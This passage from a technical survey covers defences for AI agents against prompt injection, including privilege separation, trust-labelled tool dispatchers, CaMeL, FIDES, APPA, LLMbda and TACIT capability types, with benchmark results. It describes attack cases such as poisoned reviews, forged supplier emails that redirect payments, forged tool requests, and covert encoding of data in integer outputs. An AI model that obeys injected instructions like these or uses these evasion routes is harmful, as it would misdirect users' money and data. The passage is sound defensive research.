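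*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns the exception into a general method. The quarantined model may pass four types of value to the privileged one: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from strings the programmer listed in advance. It may combine these in objects and in arrays with a small maximum length. It may pass free text only as a variable that the privileged model can't open, as in Willison's pattern, because any sentence the privileged model reads could be an instruction. The privileged model may send any information to the quarantined one, since the quarantined model can't act on it.

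For the invoice assistant, the permitted values could be:

```python
class EmailKind(Enum):
    INVOICE = "invoice"
    REMINDER = "reminder"
    QUOTE = "quote"
    COMPLAINT = "complaint"
    OTHER = "other"

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class EmailFacts:
    kind: EmailKind
    attachment: int              # position in the email's list of attachments
    mentions_new_account: bool
```

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three agents that have to react to outside text, each with and without the protection.

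The shopping agent followed 500 instructions to find products in WebShop, a simulated store. An attacker added text to a review of the right product, claiming that the product was a banned substance and telling the agent to leave the page. In the protected version, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on how relevant it was. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews.

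The calendar agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker, posing as the other person, asked for the user's whole calendar. The protected version reduced the emails to a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of one-hour slots.

The third agent tried to fix 180 real bugs in open-source software. The attacker added a line to the bug report asking for an extra file. In the protected version, the quarantined model described the bug by its category, the scale of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code, with the files identified by number. A planning model, which hadn't seen the report, wrote three plans from this description. A judge that had seen the report returned only the number of the best plan.

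| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack, unprotected | Same, protected | Successful attacks, unprotected | Same, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost no performance, because they needed only a few numbers or time slots. The bug-fixing agent repaired 81 bugs instead of 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the importance of the bug report's wording, which the privileged model could no longer read. They also had to test extensively to find a suitable set of fields for that agent.

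The zeros are limited evidence because each study used one fixed attack text and counted only that attack's goal, such as the extra file. The results wouldn't include an attack that sent the bug-fixing agent to the wrong lines of code. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent such deception. The shopping agent's median gives some protection because one hostile review barely moves it, but a seller who writes more than half the reviews controls it.

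### How much one answer can carry

Restricting the output's type limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose between. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is a choice between two values.

| Answer | Possible values | Bits | What an attacker can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | Whether a branch runs |
| One of five categories | 5 | 2.3 | Any of five prepared responses |
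| 64-bit integer | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 | Any German bank account |

The last entry follows from the format. A German IBAN has 18 digits after its country code and check digits, and those 18 digits fit in a 64-bit integer. The program can calculate the check digits from the rest. The integer can therefore contain the thief's account number even if, as Jacob and colleagues argue, it can't contain an instruction. Later code could also convert a 64-bit integer into eight characters of text, which is enough for `rm -rf /`.

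Python's integers have no maximum size, so a single `int` without a declared range could encode an entire email. Jacob and colleagues limit array lengths to prevent this kind of decoding, and declaring a range for each integer serves the same purpose. The program should also reject an `attachment` number beyond the end of the list.

These limits apply to one answer. If a program gets 64 yes-or-no answers about the same email, the email's author has as much influence as they would through one 64-bit integer. If a call can also fail, failure counts as another outcome, because the attacker may be able to cause it.

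Seip and colleagues argue that even one bit can be enough to send the privileged model down a path the attacker wants. Suppose the assistant asks the quarantined model, "Has this supplier confirmed its new account?" and pays the new account if the answer is yes. A thief then only has to get the quarantined model to answer yes. The field `mentions_new_account` is also a single bit, but the programmer can make both answers tolerable. The assistant asks a clerk to phone the supplier if the field is true and pays the account on file if it is false. The worst a dishonest email can cause is an unnecessary phone call. A programmer can test any such field by asking whether it would be acceptable for the sender of the email to choose the answer.

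Some tasks fail that test because they need one particular value from an untrusted place, like the package name in the forum post. Seip and colleagues built attacks in which the false value has the same type as the correct one, so restricting the type can't stop them. Their agent hides untrusted parts of the screen from the privileged model and uses robust endorsement to let individual values through. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, it completed 86.2% of one set of tasks, compared with 18.5% for CaMeL-CUA, which keeps the privileged model from seeing the screen at all. No attack succeeded against their agent. These results depend on the user preparing a list of trusted websites and contacts beforehand, and they don't cover attacks that take over one of those sources.

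### Making the steps compulsory

A program may need several checks before it makes a payment, and a programmer can forget one or do them in the wrong order. *Typestate* lets the type checker enforce the order. A value's type includes its current state, and each operation requires one state and produces another. For example, a file must be open before a program can read it.

*LLMEffect* (Sen, 2026) uses typestate to make model output pass through declared states before it can reach a dangerous operation such as a database query or a shell command. It also labels sensitive data that a program sends to a model, and sets separate limits on an agent's productive steps and its attempts to recover from errors.

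Ordinary classes can imitate the part that concerns model output. This is how it might look in the invoice assistant (the notation isn't Sen's):

```python
def parse(reply: str) -> ParsedPayment: ...
def match_order(payment: ParsedPayment, order: Order) -> MatchedPayment: ...
def pay(payment: MatchedPayment) -> None: ...

pay(parse(reply))                         # error: not a MatchedPayment
pay(match_order(parse(reply), order))     # accepted
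```

`match_order` takes the account from the company's records and compares the amount with the order. The types guarantee that this function ran, so parsing alone no longer lets the thief's email reach `pay`. As with any opaque wrapper, they don't guarantee that the function is correct.

Unlike these classes, a full typestate system can prevent a double payment. After the call to `pay`, the value would be in a state such as "paid", which `pay` doesn't accept. In Python the variable keeps its old type, so the program can pass it to `pay` again.

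Sen presented LLMEffect as a poster in the student research competition at PLDI, a leading programming languages conference, in June 2026. The abstract describes the design and outlines a Python implementation, but reports no evaluation. According to Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*, the project's public code repository contains an analyser that flags sensitive data in prompts, unchecked model output in dangerous operations, and agent loops without proper limits. Without measurements, we don't know how many real flaws the analyser finds or how often it raises false alarms.

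Sen writes that "no existing type system or static analysis" captures the security properties of these interactions. This claim looks too broad, because *Language-Based Agent Control* appeared a month before the poster session and already uses types to control which values can reach an agent's operations. Sen's combination of data labels, typestate and loop limits may still be new.

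## How can a tool call be checked when the model chooses it at run time?

With typestate, the programmer decides that `match_order` comes before `pay`, and the type checker confirms that the code follows this order. In an agent, the model chooses the steps at run time. If a clerk tells the invoice assistant to "sort out Norden Paper", the model may look up an order, read two emails and then request a payment, or it may request the payment immediately. All these requests pass through the same line of code, roughly `tools[request.name](request.arguments)`, which the type checker examines once, before any request exists.

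When the type checker runs, nobody knows which tool the model will choose, what arguments it will write, or what it will have read by then. What the model has read matters most, because a model that has seen only the clerk's instruction and one that has also seen a thief's email can produce the same JSON. A strict checker therefore rejects the line of code that makes the call, while a lenient one accepts it for every run, including those in which the model has read the thief's email.

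Programmers usually rely on types to force every tool call through one dispatcher that accepts only arguments with trust labels. The dispatcher compares the labels at run time.

### A dispatcher for the payment tool

For the invoice assistant's payment tool, the dispatcher could look like this:

```python
LIMITS = {"supplier": T, "account": T, "amount": T, "note": U}

def dispatch(request: ToolRequest) -> Labelled:
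    if request.tool != "pay_supplier" or request.args.keys() != LIMITS.keys():
        raise UnknownRequest(request.tool)
    if not request.label <= T:                  # what had the model read?
        raise Blocked("the decision to pay")
    for name, arg in request.args.items():
        if not arg.label <= LIMITS[name]:       # where did this value come from?
            raise Blocked(name)
    payment = parse_payment({name: arg.value for name, arg in request.args.items()})
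    receipt = _pay_supplier(payment)
    label = join(request.label, *(arg.label for arg in request.args.values()))
    return Labelled(receipt, label)
```

`ToolRequest` and `Labelled` are opaque types that only the module that wraps the model can create. `request.label` is the join of the labels of everything the model had read when it made the request. It serves as the program-counter label `pc`, since it covers the decision to pay as well as the values. Each argument also has its own label, because the program may fill in a stored value that the model never read. The note is allowed to be untrusted because it is only text for the bank statement.

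| What the model has read | Where the arguments came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request and the company's records | The records | Pays |
| The same, and Norden Paper's email | The records | Blocks the decision to pay |
| The clerk's request, with the email stored unread | The account from the email | Blocks the account |
| The clerk's request, with the email stored unread | The records, and a note from the email | Pays |

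Blocking the payment in the second row is useful even though the account is the right one, because an email could also persuade the model to pay an invoice twice, and every argument would then be correct.

The types prevent code from bypassing these comparisons. `_pay_supplier` is private to the dispatcher's module, so in Rust or Java the compiler rejects a call from anywhere else. In Python the underscore is only a convention, so the project needs a lint rule to catch such calls.

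The strict rule that labels every model reply U would make this dispatcher refuse everything. Agents with labelled dispatchers therefore use the more lenient rule, which gives a reply the label of its conversation. If the model misreads the clerk's 577.50 as 5,775, the wrong amount is still labelled T, so the program also needs to compare it with the order.

### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, which appeared in 2025, has the model write its whole plan before it reads anything from outside. Its designers include Debenedetti, one of the people behind AgentDojo, and Kern, who had described Google's safe HTML types. It builds on Willison's dual-model pattern, but the privileged model writes a program instead of requesting one tool at a time. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay Norden Paper's latest invoice for order 2093, the program might be:

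```python
order = find_order(2093)
email = latest_email("Norden Paper")
amount = ask_reader("What is the total on this invoice?", email, Decimal)
pay_supplier("Norden Paper", order.account, amount, "Order 2093")
```

CaMeL handles it as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the clerk's request alone.
2. An interpreter for a restricted form of Python runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
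3. `ask_reader` sends the email to the quarantined model, which returns a number. The number is untrusted because it came from the email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy to the records for its arguments. A policy that requires a trusted amount stops this payment.

The payment would pass if the program used `order.total` from the company's records. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a second payment because the program contains only one. The instruction can change the amount, but the policy checks that.

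This protection limits flexibility. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. If a clerk writes "do whatever this file tells you", nobody can list the steps before reading the file. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on such a task with its policies switched off, the model worked around this by writing a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. This let the file's author choose the tools, and two attacks succeeded.

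They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a string made the whole string trusted, which breaks the basic rule that a string with any untrusted part is untrusted. CaMeL has no proof that would have ruled out this error.

In the same 2026 study, they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models:

| Model | Policies | Tasks finished without an attack | Successful attacks |
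|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

(The 48 are 16 tasks, each run three times. The attack counts differ because some runs didn't complete.)

The policies cut the number of finished tasks by nearly half, and on this benchmark they had few attacks left to stop. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan first is enough to stop the attack. Only the other 47 pairings really test the policies, and even those use AgentDojo's fixed attack texts, which nobody tailored to CaMeL.

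### FIDES labels the conversation

Most agents decide one step at a time, using what they have just learned. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, kept that way of working when they built FIDES at Microsoft. FIDES maintains a label for the whole conversation:

1. The model requests a tool call, and FIDES checks it against the tool's policy.
2. The tool returns a result whose fields have separate labels. An email's date might be T and its body U.
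3. If a field would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible.
4. The model can pass the variable to another tool, ask an isolated model a question about it, or open it. If it opens the variable, the conversation takes on the variable's label.

FIDES applies two main policies. A tool with real consequences may run only if the conversation that led to the call is trusted. A tool that sends information out may run if every recipient is allowed to read that information. For the second policy, each value's label also includes a set of permitted readers, and a combined value keeps only the readers shared by all its parts. Suppose the purchasing team and supplier A may read one quote, while the purchasing team and supplier B may read another. Only the purchasing team may then read a summary of both.

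A policy can also consider how much information a value can carry. In FIDES, a label can include the value's type, with true-or-false answers ranked lowest, then fixed choices, then free text. A programmer can then let an untrusted yes or no influence a tool call but refuse untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted outputs in their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed them.

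The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove, *explicit secrecy*, is weaker than noninterference. It covers the data that moves along the path the agent took, but not what an observer learns from the choice of path. They considered noninterference too restrictive because it would practically forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. The same gap affects trust. FIDES can block a payment that an email caused, but if an email leads the agent to skip a payment that was due, there is no call to check.

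In tests from May 2025 using GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent that had no policies and put everything it read into the conversation. With policies, no attacks succeeded against either that agent or FIDES. AgentDojo scored three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and rejected all three. Their reasons included that the policy had blocked the call or that the attack had only altered some text.

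The cost shows in the share of tasks that each agent finished when nobody attacked:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted fields lets the agent complete a good part of the tasks that the policies would otherwise block. The travel tasks are an exception, for two reasons. Their tools may run in an untrusted conversation as long as no secret leaks, so the basic agent completes as many of them with the policies as without. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables in FIDES. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES finished 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

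### One untrusted email spoils the rest of the conversation

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to read this morning's emails and answer the simple ones. The model has to open them, which makes the conversation untrusted. If the clerk then types "now pay the rent", the dispatcher blocks the payment, even though no email mentioned the rent. An invoice assistant that followed Biba's 1977 rules would have the same problem.

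*Over-tainting* happens when a label spreads to results that the untrusted text didn't influence. It is worse with language models than in ordinary code, where a checker can see which variables went into a sum. Any sentence in a model's conversation might have affected any word of its reply, so a cautious system has to assume that all of them did. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which several of them had helped to develop. It looks for the messages a reply depended on and generates the reply again from those alone.

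Some of the damage is avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the model fetched the full list of channels anyway, which made its conversation untrusted for no benefit. In other tasks it is unavoidable, because the right next step depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks in this group, but only 5% of the office tasks.

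When a policy blocks a tool call, the agent can always ask a person to approve it. Commercial agents already ask for approval before most actions with consequences. Labels let an agent skip that request whenever a call satisfies the policy. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, therefore argue that such systems should be compared by how many approval requests remain.

The agent Prudentia adds three things to FIDES. Tool descriptions state the policies, so the model can see which calls would violate them. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. The model can also ask the user to endorse a variable's contents when opening it, which keeps the conversation trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a protected tool, the user answers one question instead of ten.

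On AgentDojo with GPT-5, in results from February 2026, the differences were large:

| Agent (GPT-5) | Finished with no approvals | Finished with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labelled conversation, nothing hidden | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

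These gains depend on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and it finished fewer tasks without help (42.5% compared with 50.3%). Planning also costs money. An average banking task on GPT-4o cost 3.9 cents with Prudentia, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 0.4 cents with labels alone.

Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would stop a malicious call. That assumption should be more realistic when the person is asked fewer questions, but each endorsement now covers much more. A clerk who endorses an email with ten jobs also endorses an eleventh in small print, and the assistant can then act on the eleventh without asking again. The design of the dialog therefore matters a great deal, but they leave it to future work.

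### APPA looks for a way to recover

A blocked agent often tries again. In most of Kolluri and colleagues' failed runs, the agent kept repeating actions that the policy refused. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a refusal starts a search for something that would make the call acceptable.

Some tools read and send data in a single call, such as one that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it. If the dispatcher compares only the labels from before the call, it finds nothing secret and lets the email go. APPA adds the label of whatever the tool is declared to read, then checks the call against the combined labels. When the tool returns, APPA also checks the actual output before the model sees it.

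If a check fails, reading more data can't fix the problem, because further reading can only add restrictions. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this, and identify what can help:

- *A missing step.* If the policy requires a manager's review before a refund, the agent can request the review.
- *A ruling on one call.* A person, a fixed rule or another model approves this exact call with these exact arguments. The labels don't change, so the approval can't be used for anything else.
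- *A registered transformation.* Code that the company trusts produces a cleaned version of a value, for instance with personal details removed.
- *A child branch.* A copy of the agent reads the untrusted text and sends back a small structured answer. APPA then discards the copy's conversation.

APPA searches the combinations the company has registered and reports a route if one exists. For the invoice assistant, a child branch could read the morning's emails and return the order numbers and the kind of each message. The main conversation would stay trusted, and the clerk could still pay the rent.

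The child's answer may contain whole numbers within a range, fixed choices and similar values, but no free text. A hijacked child can still return the wrong order number, so Kravchenko and colleagues leave the company to decide whether to trust the answer. Discarding the branch also doesn't undo anything its tools have done, such as sending an email.

They tested APPA with three models on the 24 tasks in AgentThreatBench and on 20 office workflows of their own. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA's protection, and APPA finished between 87% and 91% of the tasks in the office workflows. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the suggested routes lowered that completion rate from 88% to 35%, and removing child branches instead lowered it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case, so these recovery features help APPA finish tasks rather than block attacks.

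Two FIDES configurations finished only 36% to 46% of the office workflows and let 26% to 35% of the attacks through. This comparison is less informative because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those configurations themselves, and they acknowledge that the policies lacked rules that the workflows test, such as the exact recipient or the order of steps. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and ordinary prompts, one FIDES configuration finished more AgentThreatBench tasks than APPA (72.5% against 64.2%).

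They left out AgentDojo, arguing that leading models now resist its injection texts without any defence. If so, a low attack rate on AgentDojo with a current model is weak evidence that the defence around the model works, and the CaMeL runs with GPT-5.2 are better evidence of CaMeL's cost than of its protection. The models may still be vulnerable to tailored attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

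### LLMbda and its machine-checked proof

The mistakes in CaMeL's interpreter show that the code that tracks the labels also needs to be checked. Garby and colleagues address this problem with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which the label rules are part of the language's definition. It adds operations on conversations to the lambda calculus, a minimal language that consists of functions and their application. A program can send a message, receive a reply, clear the conversation, or *fork* it, which means working on a temporary copy.

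With these operations, a program can consult a quarantined model in one line, shown here in simplified notation:

```text
kind = fork (clear; ask("What kind of email is this? " + email))
```

The program copies the conversation, empties the copy, gives the model the email there, and then returns to the original. `kind` is untrusted because it came from the email, but the main conversation remains trusted because it never contained the email.

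A reply can also be a program, which LLMbda runs immediately. The `pc` label starts at the label of the conversation that produced the code. If the model read an untrusted email before writing the code, everything the code computes is untrusted, whatever the code looks like.

Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that the model writes while the agent is running. The theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs. If both always finish, every trusted result has exactly the same probability in each. If they sometimes fail to finish, the trusted results can differ a little:

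```text
difference  ≤  (chance that run 1 doesn't finish + chance that run 2 doesn't finish) / 2
```

The difference here is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the probabilities of each result. If each run gets stuck one time in ten, an attacker can shift the distribution of trusted results by at most 10%.

A second theorem shows that endorsing a value can't cause secrets to leak. A third shows that the interpreter, which runs the agent and calls the model, behaves as the language's definition requires, provided the model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation. Lean has checked all three proofs.

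The theorems take the labels as given. If a programmer labels an email T or forgets the check inside a payment tool, the proofs still hold even though the thief gets paid. The theorems also assume that all data sources are inside the program, so the test agent used a simulated bank written in LLMbda. The proofs don't cover the network request to the model, which is ordinary code.

That agent, called Randori, avoids over-tainting by first trying its plan on an artificial bank account whose contents are safe to trust. It repairs the plan until it works, and only then runs it on the account in the benchmark. Without this step, the error message from a failed plan might contain text from an email, and a model that read the message could no longer write a trusted plan. The model can also write endorsements into the plan before it has seen any outside text.

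On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori finished 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. With only 16 different tasks, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, and Randori enforces only part of CaMeL's policy. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following a text file, which the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, LLMbda blocks this payment, but it also blocks the payment when the file is genuine, because the labels don't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when the user has told the agent to follow the file.

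### Did the model really make this request?

A labelled dispatcher relies on `ToolRequest` being genuine, which its opaque type guarantees within a single process. But agents also save and resume conversations, accept messages over a network and pass requests between processes. Each time, the request turns back into JSON, which anyone can write, so the type no longer guarantees that it is genuine.

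In August 2026, the security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi showed that flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel let forged requests reach tools (The Hacker News, 2026). In several of the attacks, the model never ran, so instructions in its prompt and filters on its output made no difference.

An attacker needed a different kind of access to exploit each flaw. In AWS's managed service, a logged-in caller could send a message formatted as a model's tool request, and the service would run the tool. In Google's development kit, someone who could alter a saved session could forge a person's approval of a sensitive tool. Vercel's software ran requests from any process that appeared to be an approved helper, so malicious code inside a sandbox could use tools outside it. It is unclear from the advisories whether anyone exploited the flaws before the companies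 fixed them.

AWS now rejects tool requests that come from the caller. Google compares each approval with the tool and arguments in the original request. Vercel issues a short-lived authorisation for each request that it observes from the model, and accepts it once. The invoice assistant could do much the same:

```python
def accept(message: bytes) -> ToolRequest:
    claim = parse_claim(message)
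    issued = pending.pop(claim.id)        # an error if unknown or already used
    if (claim.tool, claim.values) != (issued.tool, issued.values):
        raise Forged(claim.id)
    return issued
```

The module around the model adds each request to `pending` when the model's reply arrives. `accept` returns that stored request instead of building one from the message, because an attacker who can forge a request can also write "trusted" next to every argument. The store has to be out of the attacker's reach, unlike the saved sessions in Google's case. A program that can't keep such a store can sign each request with a secret key and check the signature later. Vercel's software offers these signatures as an option for approvals.

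A genuine request can still be untrusted, because the model may have made it after reading an attacker's email. The dispatcher therefore still has to compare the labels.

Strands, AWS's open-source library for building agents, still has a similar shortcut. If the last message in a conversation contains a tool request, Strands runs the tool without calling the model. In April, a contributor proposed removing the shortcut, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. AWS now warns developers in its documentation to build the message history from their own application and not from anything a caller can influence.

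## Can a type checker vet programs that the model writes?

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice assistant which suppliers have raised their prices this year, and by how much. None of its tools provides that, and the small language for invoice sums can't express it. The model could request the orders one tool call at a time, but a short program that loops over all of them would work better. The assistant would then have to run code that the model wrote, as it originally did with `eval`.

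No wrapper type can make arbitrary Python safe, but some languages have types that limit what a program can do. In those languages, the assistant can give a compiler the model's program and the type it must have, and run the program only if it type-checks. The check happens while the agent is running but before the generated program starts.

Ordinary types are too weak to vet programs that the model writes. A Python function can delete files and still have the return type `int`.

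### Capabilities and effect types

A *capability* is a value that a program can't forge and whose possession is the permission to use something. In Scala, a language that usually runs on the same platform as Java, a function could receive a capability for one file like this:

```scala
def saveReport(out: File^): Unit =
  out.write("Three suppliers raised their prices.")
```

`saveReport` can write to the file because its caller passed that file in. If the language offers no other route to the disk, a program that holds only `out` can't touch any other file. The `^` tells the compiler to track the capability, and the types of functions then record which capabilities they hold on to:

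```scala
val save  = (s: String) => out.write(s)      // String ->{out} Unit
val count = (s: String) => s.length          // String -> Int
```

The names in braces are the function's *capture set*. `save` has `out` in its capture set, so calling it may change the file. `count` has an empty capture set, which makes it *pure*, meaning it computes a result from its input and does nothing else.

An *effect type* states which outside actions a computation may perform. Haskell, a language built around pure functions, gives everything that touches the outside world the type `IO`:

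```haskell
factorial :: Int -> Int                -- can only compute
system    :: String -> IO ExitCode     -- runs a shell command
```

*Language-Based Agent Control* builds a calculator on this distinction. The surrounding program asks the model for a program of type `Int`. A user may ask it to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, and the model may oblige. But once the program runs a command, its type is `IO Int`, and the compiler rejects it. (The calculator can still loop for ever, because `Int` doesn't promise that a program finishes.)

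### Why casts and reflection have to go

Scala and Haskell also contain features that defeat these types. A cast can pass `save` off as pure:

```scala
val innocent = save.asInstanceOf[String -> Unit]
```

Reflection lets a running program look up a class by name and call its methods, and the compiler can't tell which ones. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` runs an outside action and returns the result as an ordinary value, so a program of type `Int` could delete files. Even a print function that needs no capability is a problem, since a program can use it to print a secret.

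The designers of Python's `LiteralString` tolerated casts because they trusted developers not to abuse them. When a model writes the program, it may have just read an attacker's email, and it can write a cast as easily as any other code, so the language itself has to forbid casts.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, compile all model-written code in Scala's *safe mode*, which bans unchecked casts, reflection and the annotations that switch checks off. Generated code may use only global functions that are themselves safe, which rules out the standard print functions. Safe Haskell, a restricted form of Haskell that programmers select with a compiler flag, excludes `unsafePerformIO` and similar features.

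Libraries sometimes need an unsafe feature internally. For example, a cache that remembers earlier results changes memory, but in a way that callers can't notice. A programmer can mark such a module `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler accepts the mark without checking it, so one wrong mark can undo the protection. Machine-checked proofs cover the core of Scala's capture checking, which is still an experimental feature. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a further argument is needed to show that safe mode provides its intended guarantees.

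The type checker allows programs that may throw exceptions, because a program can divide by zero or run out of memory at almost any point. An error message could leak a secret, so the surrounding system catches exceptions at run time and can treat them as secret too.

### Scoped permissions and sealed data in TACIT

Odersky, who designed Scala, and his colleagues built these ideas into TACIT. An agent connects to it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools, and sends it Scala code. TACIT compiles the code in safe mode, runs it if it passes, and returns the output or the compiler's errors.

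Generated code can reach files only inside a block that requests a directory:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/invoices/2026") {
  println(access("/invoices/2026/norden.txt").read())     // accepted
}

val later = requestFileSystem("/invoices/2026") {
  () => access("/invoices/2026/norden.txt").read()        // rejected
}
```

The second block tries to return a function that would read the file afterwards. That function has the file permission in its capture set, and the permission exists only inside the block, so the compiler rejects the return. TACIT checks the paths at run time and refuses any outside the directory. Network access works the same way with a list of hosts, and starting other programs works the same way with a list of commands.

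In these examples, the generated code itself names the directory. The types keep a program within what it requested, but a separate rule must limit what it may request. In TACIT, that rule belongs in the library.

TACIT's main protection is a wrapper called `Classified`. Files in certain directories come back inside it, and generated code can work on the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method:

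```scala
val contract = readClassified("/contracts/norden.txt")
contract.map(text => text.length)         // accepted
contract.map(text => println(text))       // rejected: println needs a capability
```

The result of `map` is also `Classified`. If the program prints it, the model receives only asterisks, while the user sees the real text through a separate channel. The program can also send classified text to a second model that the company trusts, such as one running on its own computers, and the answer is also classified. The cloud model that wrote the program can therefore have a contract summarised without receiving its text.

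### What the TACIT experiments tested

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues set up a small software project with API keys, a database and confidential documents in a secret directory. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injection attacks, then added 11 prompts in which the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran all 131 trials on two models, once with the secrets wrapped and once with the secrets as plain strings, and counted the trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output.

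| Model | Trials | Leaks with `Classified` | Leaks with plain strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

The wrapper didn't lower either model's completion rate on the ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Sonnet's rate was lower without the wrapper partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

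This is good evidence about secrets but much weaker evidence about untrusted data reaching a sink, because no trial tested whether an attacker could make the agent do something harmful with a permission it had. Odersky and colleagues argue that an injection can do real harm only by sending private data somewhere unauthorised or by triggering something outside the agent's capabilities. The thief's email is a counterexample, because the invoice assistant needs permission to pay suppliers, and that permission also covers a payment to the wrong account.

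Odersky and colleagues also moved AgentDojo's four settings to TACIT. The port in effect treats outside text as a secret: functions that return emails, web pages, hotel reviews or bank transactions now give `Classified` values, so the model that writes the programs doesn't read that text. One of 1,926 attacks counted as successful. A user asked for a booking at one hotel, and the attacker planted praise for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo's scorer found the other hotel's name in the answer. The researchers reasonably blame the scorer, since the user was allowed to read the reviews.

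They report no run of these settings without the protection, so it isn't clear how many attacks the models would have resisted anyway. The completion rates stand next to figures that CaMeL's developers had published for the same two models:

| Model | System | Bank | Office | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
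| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT and CaMeL comparable. That holds for banking tasks, but o4-mini finished far fewer office and Slack tasks with TACIT than with CaMeL. They don't explain CaMeL's 1.4% result on travel tasks.

The port's payment function, `sendMoney`, would worry the invoice assistant's programmer because it takes the recipient as an ordinary `String`, so no type distinguishes an account on file from one in an email. According to the instructions given to the model, side effects inside a `map` run immediately, which suggests that a program may send money from inside one. If so, a program that extracts an account number from a forged bill and pays it would pass the type check.

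### Can models write code this strict?

Having to write Scala with capture checking made little difference to how well models did on two benchmarks, even though capture checking is rare in the code they learn from. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher writing Scala than making ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs.

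Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the Scala programs for τ²-bench needed another attempt, depending on the model and setting, and one or two retries were usually enough. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. For instance, the models repeatedly wrote dollar signs without accounting for their special meaning in some Scala strings. Compilation takes less than a second, so most of the time for a retry is spent waiting for the model.

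The shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala. A company also has to describe its own tools in Scala, which took a few hundred lines for each τ²-bench setting.

### Commands outside the language

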